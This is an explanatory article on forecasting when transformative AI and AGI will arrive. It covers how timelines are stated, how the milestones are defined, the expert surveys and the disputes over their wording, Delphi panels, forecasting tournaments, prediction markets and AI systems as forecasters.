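# Forecasting Transformative AI and Artificial General Intelligence with Holistic Frameworks

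## What is being forecast and how a forecast is stated

A timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated milestone. Most attention goes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people, and to transformative AI, which would change society greatly, by many definitions as much as the industrial revolution did. *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, 2019) traces surveys on the subject back to one held in 1972 at a University College London lecture series. Forecasts now come from AI researchers who answer questionnaires, generalists with good forecasting records, traders on prediction markets, small groups that build mathematical models, and the heads of AI companies.

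The people who use these forecasts also vary. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list government officials who set national policy, investors who allocate capital and laboratory leaders who plan research. The review reports that expert estimates of when AGI will arrive have moved over about five years from around mid-century toward the near term, and that some company leaders expect it within one to four years. A government official and a venture capitalist can accept the same probabilities and still act differently, because they weigh security risks and the benefits of innovation differently.

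### Probabilities over dates

A forecast is better stated as a probability distribution over dates than as a single year, because a single year doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. Let F(t) be the probability that the event has happened by date t. F cannot fall as t gets later. The 10th, 50th (median) and 90th percentiles are the dates at which F reaches 10%, 50% and 90% respectively. If the forecaster thinks the event may never happen, F can level off below 100%, and percentiles above that level have no date.

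Eli Lifland gave a forecast of this kind in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). His 10th percentile for the full automation of coding at a leading AI company was mid-2027, his median was mid-2032, and his 90th percentile was 2085. The median is five years after the 10th percentile, while the 90th percentile is more than fifty years after the median. This skew is normal in the field because an event that has not yet happened cannot arrive earlier than today but could be decades away.

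When a forecast's probability curve is lopsided, the median year and the most likely year (the mode) differ, and a forecaster can truthfully give either one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the remaining 47% thinly over later years and "never". The most likely year is 2027. The cumulative probability is 45% at the end of 2029 and passes 50% during 2030, so the median is 2030.

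This difference has caused confusion. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a narrative scenario of very fast progress, placed the decisive events in 2027. That was the team's most likely year when the scenario was published in April 2025, but their medians were later, as they explained in a note added that November. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) records that Kokotajlo's median for AGI at publication was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario's prose, wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* (Astral Codex Ten) that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. He suggested that readers treat the story as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

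By January 2026 several newspapers, including the *Guardian* and the *Independent*, had compared the old most likely year, 2027, with newer median figures and reported the difference as a delay. Kokotajlo's median had moved later, from 2028 to the end of 2030, but measuring from 2027 overstates the move by about a year. Some of the articles also attributed a date to Kokotajlo that came from Lifland's settings in the group's online model. That date was the model's output with every input set to its median value, which the AI Futures Project warns can differ considerably from the median of many simulated runs.

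Giving at least two points on the curve prevents much of this. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* does this well by reporting that surveyed experts think it unlikely (20%) that automating all tasks or occupations will become feasible by 2048, but likely (80%) by 2103. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that experts have disagreed for so long that most people should adopt a broad distribution covering both "short" and "long" timelines, rather than choosing one. Early dates still matter under a broad distribution. Lifland's curve is very broad, and half of its probability falls before the middle of 2032.

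### Judgment, statistics and scenarios

Forecasters have three kinds of methods for drawing such a curve. Judgmental methods collect opinions through surveys, structured rounds of anonymous questioning, prediction markets or teams of proven forecasters. Statistical methods calculate a forecast from past data, using anything from a straight line through a few points to a large economic model. Scenario methods describe several plausible futures and how each might come about, and many practitioners regard them more as aids to thinking and planning than as predictions.

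Gruetzemacher notes that statistical methods do badly where past data are scarce or the system is complex, and that experts' reliability on distant events is doubtful. Scenarios often come without probabilities. A holistic framework combines statistical methods, expert judgment and scenarios. Measured trends inform the experts, expert judgment corrects the trends, and the resulting forecast describes possible paths as well as giving a date. Gruetzemacher calls forecasts that consist only of dates "undesirable", since planners can't learn from a date alone what leads up to the event or what might follow from it.

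### Defining the event

Forecasters must define the event before they can use any of these methods. In policy exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they believed they had.

Transformative AI is defined by its effects. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed defining it as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". This avoids having to decide what counts as human-level intelligence, since a set of narrow systems could qualify if together they changed the world enough. The definition is vague about how much change is enough, but some modelers have since set numerical thresholds, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

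Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to remove some of the vagueness by separating three levels of change, drawn from economic history. At the lowest level, a technology transforms one important domain, as nuclear weapons transformed warfare and international relations but were not widely used elsewhere in the economy. The middle level consists of general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which spread through many sectors and lead to further inventions. The highest level consists of the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which changed the course of population, wealth and military power across whole civilizations. On this reading, electricity alone would not meet Karnofsky's threshold.

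In their account, all the levels involve practically irreversible change, which no group could undo even with the will, the knowledge and the resources. Their example is again electricity, whose removal today would very likely cost lives on a catastrophic scale. The criterion helps to exclude fashions and passing disruptions, but it is less useful for dating an event, because it may become clear only long afterwards that a change is irreversible. Gruetzemacher's own definition in the framework paper is even looser. It covers any set of AI technologies with the *potential* to dramatically reshape social structures or the quality of life of social groups, and a technology can have that potential years before the change occurs.

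Forecast probabilities depend heavily on how large an impact AI must have to count. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026. The institute asked its standing panel to place AI's impact by 2040 on a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. On average the experts gave 35% to the level of electricity, 24% to that of agriculture and 11% to that of the rise of humans. They therefore put 70% on an impact at electricity's level or higher, and half that, 35%, on one at agriculture's level or higher.

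AGI is usually defined by ability, most commonly the ability to do work. OpenAI's charter uses the phrase "most economically valuable work", and Sarma and colleagues similarly require systems to perform most such work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. They concede that both "most" and the list of tasks are open to interpretation. Other researchers test mental abilities instead. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues divided general intelligence into ten domains borrowed from psychology and in 2025 scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57% of a well-educated adult's level. Such a score is easier to track from one model to the next, but it does not show whether a model could do a person's job.

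High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the milestone forecast in the largest surveys of AI researchers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) define it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to disregard tasks in which being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". The combined answers put the chance of HLMI at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047.

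An older and much easier HLMI is still in circulation. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in a survey of 2012 and 2013, used the term for machines able to do most human professions about as well as a typical person. Sarma and colleagues print that wording as the usual survey definition and in one passage attach it to the results of Grace and colleagues, whose respondents had answered about every task, not most professions. Anyone who relied on the passage would take 2047 as the date for a far lower bar. The RAND team also describe the survey's companion milestone, the full automation of labor, as something that requires deployment in the economy. In the survey it requires only that machines *could* do every occupation better and more cheaply, with the same instruction to ignore adoption. (Its median was 2116, almost seventy years after HLMI, although the two events are nearly the same, so the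 wording of a question evidently counts for a great deal.)

The Forecasting Research Institute wrote a tighter definition of AGI for its panel. The system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. This is easier to meet than HLMI in that it leaves out physical work, tolerates some failures and allows a higher price, but harder in that customers must be able to buy the system. The institute counts AGI as having arrived when more than half of the panelists agree that such a system exists. A footnote in the same post summarizes the milestone less precisely, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work.

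The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has largely stopped using the term AGI and forecasts a sequence of narrower milestones, most of them inside AI companies. An Automated Coder exists once the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher can also do the rest of AI research and matches the best human researchers in "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, equals or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of cognitive work. The project uses this definition when it plots dates for "AGI". The exact definitions, which the project published for use in its model, include limits on computing power. The table lists these milestones alongside the two from surveys.

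| Milestone | Standard of comparison | Work covered | Limit on cost or computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | Human workers | Every task | Cheaper than people |
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute panel | Professionals at the 90th percentile in 2025 | 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Five times the cost of human labor |
| Automated Coder | A company's human coders working without AI | All coding at that company | 5% of the company's computing power |
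| Superhuman AI Researcher | A research staff in which everyone matches the best member | Research taste, plus everything an Automated Coder does | 1% of the company's computing power for research taste, 5% for coding |
| TED-AI | Top human experts | 95% of remote jobs in the United States | Half of US AI computing power to do any tenth of those jobs |

The computing limits exclude a system that can match a company's staff only by using all of the company's machines. The three company milestones also share a hypothetical test in which the AI is placed in the present day and competes with today's workforce. Without this fixed baseline, the standard would rise as AI tools improved and made engineers faster, and the AI would be compared with engineers whose speed came partly from AI.

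Milestones with similar names can have very different requirements. In April 2025 the same forecasters' headline milestone was a "superhuman coder", which had to match a company with thirty times as many programmers, all as good as its best one and working thirty times as fast. An Automated Coder need not be nearly as efficient. A fair comparison of their 2025 and 2026 forecasts has to use the same milestone for both.

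### Capability, deployment and transformation

Two people who agree on what AGI is may still be forecasting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three. The first is when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. The second is its deployment in widely used products and workflows. The third is the onset of transformation, when the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states become large enough to measure. They observe that computer scientists mostly forecast when a capability will exist, while economists mostly forecast its economic effects.

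Their example is a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts no major labor impact until 2045. Suppose a laboratory has a system in 2030 that can do most office work. Legal, regulatory or strategic constraints may delay its release to customers. Firms then have to reorganize before they can use it well, and the effects will appear in national statistics even later. If all that takes fifteen years, both forecasts are correct. That would be faster than with electricity, which raised productivity across American manufacturing only two to four decades after factories began to adopt it.

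It is disputed whether the precedent of electricity applies to AI. Software spreads through existing networks and doesn't need new wiring, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. A sufficiently capable AI could also do some of the reorganizing that its adoption requires. The two predictions are compatible, but neither supports the other. The economist needs to explain why firms would go so long without using cheap, capable AI, and the decades it took to adopt electricity are only part of an explanation.

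The milestones above mark different stages, from capability to deployment to social change. HLMI concerns only capability, because respondents had to ignore adoption. The institute's AGI also requires some deployment, since the system must be on sale. An Automated Coder could exist while almost every job outside AI companies continued as before, and transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense arrives only when society changes. Which stage matters depends on the decision. A dangerous capability can do harm before it is widely used, so security officials have to watch for its first appearance, while those who plan schools and job training can wait for evidence from the labor market.

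Some disagreements remain even after definitions and stages are clear. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing.

### Forecasts with conditions

Many published timelines are conditional on certain assumptions. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) made more specific assumptions for their estimate of the superhuman coder in *Timelines Forecast*: no large catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war, no slowdown imposed by governments or AI companies, and no serious break in supply chains.

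A condition of this kind usually makes the forecast date earlier than it would be in a plain prediction. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a milestone a 50% chance by 2030 if nobody slows AI development and a 10% chance if somebody does, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely. The plain probability is then 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%. Quoting the 50% without its condition would overstate the probability by 12 percentage points.

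Forecasters can lose track of whether their dates allow for non-technical slowdowns. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that its documents had implied such an allowance, but that its members had not thought much about the matter and some had assumed the opposite. The group decided that from then on its dates would describe a world in which AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, which its members consider more informative than a guess at how likely various degrees of slowdown are. A reader who wants to know what will actually happen still needs that guess from another source.

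The dates in the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI forecast depend on a different kind of condition, that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert put an 80% chance on this. If it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which are approximate because the figures are medians of answers to separate questions. The experts collectively therefore reach an even chance of AGI somewhere between 2050 and 2065, although the heading in the institute's post reads as if it were 2050.

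Forecasts can also be more useful when they are conditional. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official learns little from a 20% chance of some event about whether a given policy would change that chance. They recommend asking how the expected dates would shift under different levels of investment or different diplomatic arrangements. The official can then compare a forecast that assumes the policy with one that doesn't.

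### Five things to check

A forecast is complete when a reader can fill in all of the following.

- Event: what has to happen, in the forecaster's own wording, and whether it concerns a capability, its deployment or its effects on society.
- Probability: whether the figure is a median, a most likely year or some other point on the curve, and whether the forecaster allows for the event never happening.
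- Date: the year attached to that probability, preferably with an early and a late date on either side.
- Condition: what the forecaster assumed about slowdowns, disasters and supplies, and whether the figure already supposes that the event will occur.
- Date of issue: when the forecaster made the estimate, which may be long before it appeared in print. Grace and colleagues collected their answers in October 2023 and published the journal article in October 2025. Views can move much faster than that: according to the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

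## Asking experts, skilled forecasters and markets

The oldest way to forecast when human-level AI will arrive is to ask experts. Donald Michie polled participants at the London lectures of 1972, and most thought that something like human-level machine intelligence would take fifty years or more. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) counts eleven further surveys between 2006 and its own. Several drew on small or unusual groups. One had 21 respondents, all at an AGI conference. More than 40% of the 170 responses to Müller and Bostrom's survey came from AGI groups, which also gave the earliest dates. Most people who attend an AGI conference already believe that AGI is achievable. In a survey by Toby Walsh, two groups of AI and robotics experts gave median dates of 2065 and 2061 for human-level machines, while readers of an online article about a poker-playing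 program gave a median of 2039.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, invites everyone it can reach who has recently published at the leading AI venues to take its surveys. In 2022 it invited authors from two conferences, and 738 took part. In 2023 it invited authors from six venues, and 2,778 took part.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods explains how Grace recruited them. Her team wrote individually to about 20,000 researchers, offered them around $50, sent reminders, and described the subject only as "the future of AI progress" so that the survey would not especially attract people with strong views about AI risk. About 15% of those contacted answered, which is respectable for a mailing of this size (a similar survey by other researchers got 4%) but leaves the opinions of most of the field unknown. The team therefore looked up the backgrounds of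 many who had not replied. People with a first degree from an Asian university were somewhat less likely to respond, and those who did respond expected HLMI sooner, so a complete response might have produced a slightly earlier date. But checking backgrounds would not reveal whether some researchers deleted the invitation because they consider such forecasts worthless.

Each respondent saw one of two forms of the date questions. In the fixed-probability form, people gave the number of years within which they thought the milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. In the fixed-year form, they gave the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years (10, 20 and 50 for the full automation of labor). Either way, each respondent gave three points on their own probability curve.

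Grace and colleagues then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This is a smooth curve that starts at zero and can have a long tail to the right. They combined the curves by averaging their heights at every date:

F̄(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

Here Fᵢ(t) is the probability that respondent i gives to the milestone by date t, and n is the number of respondents. The published median is the date at which F̄ reaches 50%. Averaging respondents' years instead doesn't work, because a few people give enormous numbers. Among respondents to the fixed-probability form, the median answer for when HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving was 20 years, while the mean was 1,310 years.

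An average curve can describe an opinion that nobody holds. If half the respondents give an event a 90% chance by 2060 and the other half give it 10%, the average is 50%. In a reanalysis published by AI Impacts, Tom Adamczewski found a similar split in the 2023 survey answers about the full automation of labor. For dates such as 2080 and 2100, the answers formed one large cluster near zero and another near certainty. The survey's median for that milestone therefore depends largely on the relative sizes of the two groups.

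Adamczewski also criticized the gamma curves. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not three. One respondent put the chance of an event at 90% within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. A more flexible curve that passes through all three points fixed this but barely changed the combined result. Taking the median of the individual curves instead of their mean changed it more, although Adamczewski had very little confidence that this was an improvement.

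| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in the roughly fifteen months that included the launch of ChatGPT. A separate survey in late 2019 is consistent with the small change before 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz, 2022) reported that respondents to that survey gave an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. Those who had also answered in 2016 moved their estimate from 2062 to 2076, but there were too few of them for the change to be statistically significant.

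The wider invitation list probably doesn't explain the jump in 2023, because researchers from the four added venues held much the same opinions as those from the original two. Forecasts for nearer and more concrete achievements shifted unevenly. Across the 32 tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a good high-school history essay, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, but for 11 of them it moved later.

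AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. It announced the results under the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with the subtitle "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which points to another move toward earlier dates. (The announcement calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents.)

### How wording changes the date

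The form of the question affected the forecasts more than the year that passed between the surveys. In 2023, respondents asked for probabilities at fixed years put an even chance of HLMI 34 years away, in 2057, while those asked for years at fixed probabilities put it 17 years away, in 2040. Respondents were randomly assigned to a form, so the gap comes from the wording. The published date of 2047 combines the two sets of answers, and nobody has shown which form gives the better forecast. The 2022 and 2023 results can still be compared, since AI Impacts used both forms each time. Even the later of the two 2023 answers, at 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 answer of 37.

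A larger puzzle is the 69-year gap between the forecast dates for HLMI (2047) and the full automation of labor (2116). HLMI covers every task, and an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so HLMI should bring the full automation of every occupation with it or come very close. The gap has exceeded sixty years in all three surveys for which AI Impacts has published both dates.

Slow adoption is a common explanation for the gap, but it works only if many respondents disregarded their instructions. A commenter under *High-Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested that high initial costs and legal limits could hold back the second milestone. However, respondents to both questions were told to ignore adoption, and both definitions already require machines to be cheaper than workers. Respondents may have disregarded the instructions anyway. *Shrinking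 AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, suggests that they may have pictured a world in which a few jobs, such as the priesthood, stay with humans, or may not have thought very carefully.

The order of the questions may also explain the gap. Before the question about full automation, respondents estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then named an occupation that would be among the last, so they already had a hard case in mind. No similar questions preceded the one about HLMI, so respondents could think of "every task" in the abstract. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, but this difference alone seems unlikely to add seven decades. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause.

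The survey collected one piece of evidence on which date to prefer. Researchers estimated how far their own area had come toward human-level performance since they began working in it. Projecting that pace forward gave a median of 19 more years, which is close to the 24 years that respondents gave for HLMI and far from the 93 they gave for full automation. But these estimates concern single areas of AI, and a machine that does everything cannot exist until the slowest area reaches human level.

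Adamczewski chose to treat the two questions as measurements of the same thing. The median of the pooled answers gives a 50% chance by 2073. News reports and commentary have usually quoted only the HLMI date, which is the earlier of the two.

### A survey with five levels of automation

Ross Gruetzemacher and two colleagues at Auburn University tried to avoid the difficulty by asking about partial automation. In the summer of 2018 they approached people at random at two large AI conferences in Stockholm and a smaller one in Prague on human-level AI. They collected 406 email addresses and received 164 complete answers. The questionnaire asked when AI could do a given share of the tasks that humans are currently paid to do, at least as well as a typical person. It did not mention AGI or transformative AI.

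Three of the levels allowed any collection of specialized systems. The other two required a single "broadly capable" system, which is closer to the usual idea of AGI. The table gives the median answers in years from 2018.

| Share of paid human tasks | Kind of system | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Many specialized systems | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| 90% | Many specialized systems | 10 | 25 | 50 |
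| 90% | One broad system | 15 | 32.5 | 60 |
| 99% | Many specialized systems | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| 99% | One broad system | 30 | 50 | 100 |

For specialized systems, the forecast wait doubles from 25 years for 90% of tasks to 50 years for 99%. Any milestone containing the word "all" or "every" depends on the last few percent of tasks, about which respondents were also least certain. Fifteen people gave at least one answer of more than 5,000 years, which the researchers read as "never". All fifteen did so for both of the 99% levels, but only five did so for the 50% level. The first row would be more informative than the last for a policy maker worried about employment.

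Gruetzemacher and colleagues also added four calibration questions to test respondents' forecasting skill. Respondents gave the probability of events within about three years, such as highly automated cars arriving by the end of 2019 or OpenAI's program beating professionals at the video game *Dota 2*. Most of the events were still unresolved when the paper appeared, so the team used a cruder test and flagged the 41 of 157 experts who had answered 0% or 100%, since nobody without inside information should be certain. Being flagged had no clear relation to the dates people gave. It had some relation to how wide a range of dates they gave for the 99% levels, but the team judged the results inconclusive.

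The conference a person attended was a better guide to their forecasts. Attendees in Prague gave earlier dates for every level, with narrower ranges. The sample included only 45 people from that conference, but the pattern is consistent with what Müller and Bostrom found among AGI groups.

### Delphi

Survey respondents never learn what the others think. The Delphi technique, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, lets experts learn from one another without meeting. It proceeds in rounds:

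1. A facilitator recruits a panel, often of ten to thirty people, and sends each of them the question. They answer alone and give their reasons.
2. The facilitator returns a summary with the median, the range covering the middle half of the answers, and the main reasons, all without names. Panelists may revise. Those who stay outside the middle range explain why.
3. The facilitator circulates these explanations, and the panel answers again. Further rounds follow until the answers stop moving, usually after three or four.

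The forecast is the median and middle range of the answers from the last round. If panelists give percentiles instead of single years, the facilitator can build a full probability curve from them.

As an invented example, suppose a panel's first forecasts for a milestone have a median of 2045 and a middle range of 2035 to 2070. One panelist who said 2032 explains that a necessary component already works in an unpublished prototype. Another, who said 2090, points out that the milestone as written includes physical work. In the next round, several panelists move their forecasts earlier because of the prototype, others move theirs later because they had overlooked the physical work, and the range narrows to 2038 to 2060. The panel's forecasts now reflect information that only two members had at first.

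Anonymity in a Delphi panel is supposed to give arguments more weight than the reputations of the people making them, and it lets panelists change position without losing face. But panelists also drift toward the published median because they are tired of defending an outlying view or assume the majority knows something. The range shrinks whether people are persuaded or merely conform, so a narrow final range is poor evidence of accuracy. The panelists' written reasons, which are hard to gather in a survey of thousands, may be more useful than the forecast date.

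### A tournament of arguments

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had its participants argue as well as make forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 80 specialists in subjects such as AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons, and 89 superforecasters, who had been exceptionally accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. Participants forecast the chance of human extinction and other catastrophes, along with many shorter-term matters.

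Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists. The organizers then mixed the teams, so that each side had to answer the other's arguments. Last, each team read another team's written case and made its final forecasts. A record of who changed their minds at each stage shows whether a disagreement came from missing information or from something that discussion could not remove.

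The organizers had no way to reward accuracy about the year 2100, so for distant questions they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict the other forecasters' answers and earn money for coming close. In theory, if everyone expects the rest of a capable group to reason well, the best guess about the group's answer is the answer that good reasoning leads to. But reciprocal scoring can also reward knowing the group's prejudices. The organizers also offered prizes for persuasive explanations. Months of argument did little to reduce the two sides' disagreement about AI.

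### A standing panel

Most surveys reach new people each time, so a different result may reflect a change in opinion or a change in the sample. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in 2025, surveys the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's white paper, describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. The panel also includes people from industry, policy researchers and superforecasters. Participants give numerical forecasts and explain their reasoning in writing.

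The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, produced the figure of 2050 for AGI, which depends on AGI arriving before 2100. The superforecasters gave that condition the same 80% chance as the experts did, and their median year was 2047. (It is a coincidence that this matches the HLMI date in the AI Impacts survey, which concerns a different milestone.)

Experts and superforecasters mostly agree. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the two groups gave similar forecasts on most questions in the institute's fourth wave, in late 2025, and that the experts expected more progress where they differed. By the eighth wave, the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts on the most closely watched measure. Asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, the median superforecaster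 said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same panel repeatedly, so it can track how individual forecasts change. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both the first and eighth waves, superforecasters started with lower estimates of AI's impact by 2040 but raised them by 0.39 points on Nate Silver's ten-level scale, about twice as much as the experts did. About three quarters of these returning panelists ended within one point of their initial estimate, over nine months in which AI advanced quickly.

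The experts have tended to predict specific achievements later than they happened. In the survey's fourth wave, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 33% of the problems on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that level soon after the survey closed.

### The dispute over the scenario question

LEAP's first wave included a question about three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes every human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The institute at first reported that experts gave this scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

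The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's ...* (2025) objected to the question and its presentation, and a blogger who writes as titotal explained the central error in detail. The panelists had estimated what share of the LEAP panel would, in 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality. This is different from estimating the chance of rapid progress.

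The two quantities can be very different. A panelist who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" in 2030 answers 23%, while believing there is no chance that the panel as a whole will settle on rapid progress. Another panelist thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so obvious that everyone chooses "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. This panelist also answers 23%, but here the figure is a probability. An average of such answers can't be converted into the chance of the scenario without knowing which kind of belief lay behind each one.

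The institute accepted the criticism. It reworded the passage in its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to name the rapid scenario as the closest match. The new wording corrects the report, but "closest match" is still a weak standard for the question to use. A panelist can choose the rapid scenario even if AI has cured nothing, as long as the moderate scenario fits even worse. Likewise, a world with less progress than the slow scenario would still count as slow.

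The eighth wave's AGI question also relies on the panel's later opinion, but it doesn't have the same fault. It asks for the chance that *more than half* of the panelists will agree that AGI exists. That will either happen or not, so the answer is an ordinary probability, though it is about agreement among experts and only indirectly about a machine's abilities.

The post's author added an example from an earlier survey by the same institute. The median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% among respondents who answered with a percentage, and one in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, among those who answered with odds of one in some number. People who write "5%" may mean only that something is unlikely, and a form that invites whole percentages makes very small probabilities awkward to enter. The effect should be weaker for events that people think fairly likely, such as AGI this century,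 but it matters more for the early end of a timeline, where the probabilities are small.

### Crowd platforms and prediction markets

Anyone can join a crowd platform. On Metaculus, the best known for questions about AI, forecasters enter a probability or a whole curve over dates and revise it when they like. The site combines their entries, with more weight on recent ones, and later scores everyone on the outcome. A simple score of this kind is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If a forecaster believes the chance is p but states q, the expected penalty is

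p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which is smallest when q equals p. Exaggeration in either direction costs points on average, so an honest answer is also the best strategy.

In a prediction market, traders buy a contract that pays $1 if an event occurs, and a price of 40 cents corresponds roughly to a 40% chance. Someone who thinks the chance is 60% can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up.

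Metaculus's main AGI question has close to 2,000 forecasts. According to 80,000 Hours, the combined forecast in February 2026 gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Both dates were two years later than they had been a year before. In 2020, the median forecast was fifty years away.

To count as AGI on this question, a single system must pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to expose it, assemble a complicated model car when connected to a suitable robot, score highly on an exam covering dozens of academic subjects, and solve interview-level programming problems. The model car requirement could delay the forecast date until well after AI can do most office work. But none of these conditions requires a system to carry out a project over weeks or produce a new scientific idea, so a system could meet all four and still be unable to hold a remote job.

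Several groups have made forecasts using the same definition, so comparing them shows how much the results depend on who is forecasting. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, 33 superforecasters gave a median probability of 25% by 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters who had followed AI closely, gave about 28% by 2030. Timing explains some of the difference, because ChatGPT was released between the two forecasts and in 2022 Samotsvety had itself forecast later dates. Selection explains some of the rest, because people who forecast AI on Metaculus in their spare time, or who join a team known for it, are more likely than other forecasters to think AI will be important soon.

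Rewards also weaken when a question runs for decades. A contract that pays $1 at the end of 2040 if AGI has *not* arrived by then might cost 50 cents late in 2026. A trader who thinks it has a 60% chance of paying expects a 20% gain, but over fourteen years that is about 1.3% a year. A government bond yielding 4% would turn the same 50 cents into about 87 cents with no risk. The trader therefore buys the bond, and the contract stays mispriced unless the market pays interest on the money it holds.

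People who bet that AGI will come soon can collect earlier, but their winnings may be worth little by then if AGI makes everyone far richer or causes a disaster. Metaculus doesn't tie up forecasters' money, because they compete mainly for points and reputation, but an anonymous forecaster today has little reason to care about a score that arrives in 2045. Such long-range forecasts stay sensible mostly because of the habits people acquire on questions that resolve soon.

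### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast short-term questions about as well as the best people, and most of the improvement is recent. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) runs leading models on most of the site's open questions with a fixed prompt. It also holds tournaments in which developers enter their own bots and professional forecasters answer some of the questions. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots, 111 of them from outside developers, forecast on 297 scored questions. A team of ten professionals answered 99 of these as a benchmark for the top ten bots.

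*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports how Metaculus's own bots placed in the Metaculus Cup, where bots compete directly with the public. One bot placed 37th of 551 in summer 2025 and 23rd of 539 that autumn, and another placed 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026. Each time, the bot ranked in the top tenth of the whole field but in the lower half of those who answered most of the questions.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with superforecasters. In October 2025 the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and GPT-4.5 had a score of 0.101. By July 2026 the institute had published a post titled *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

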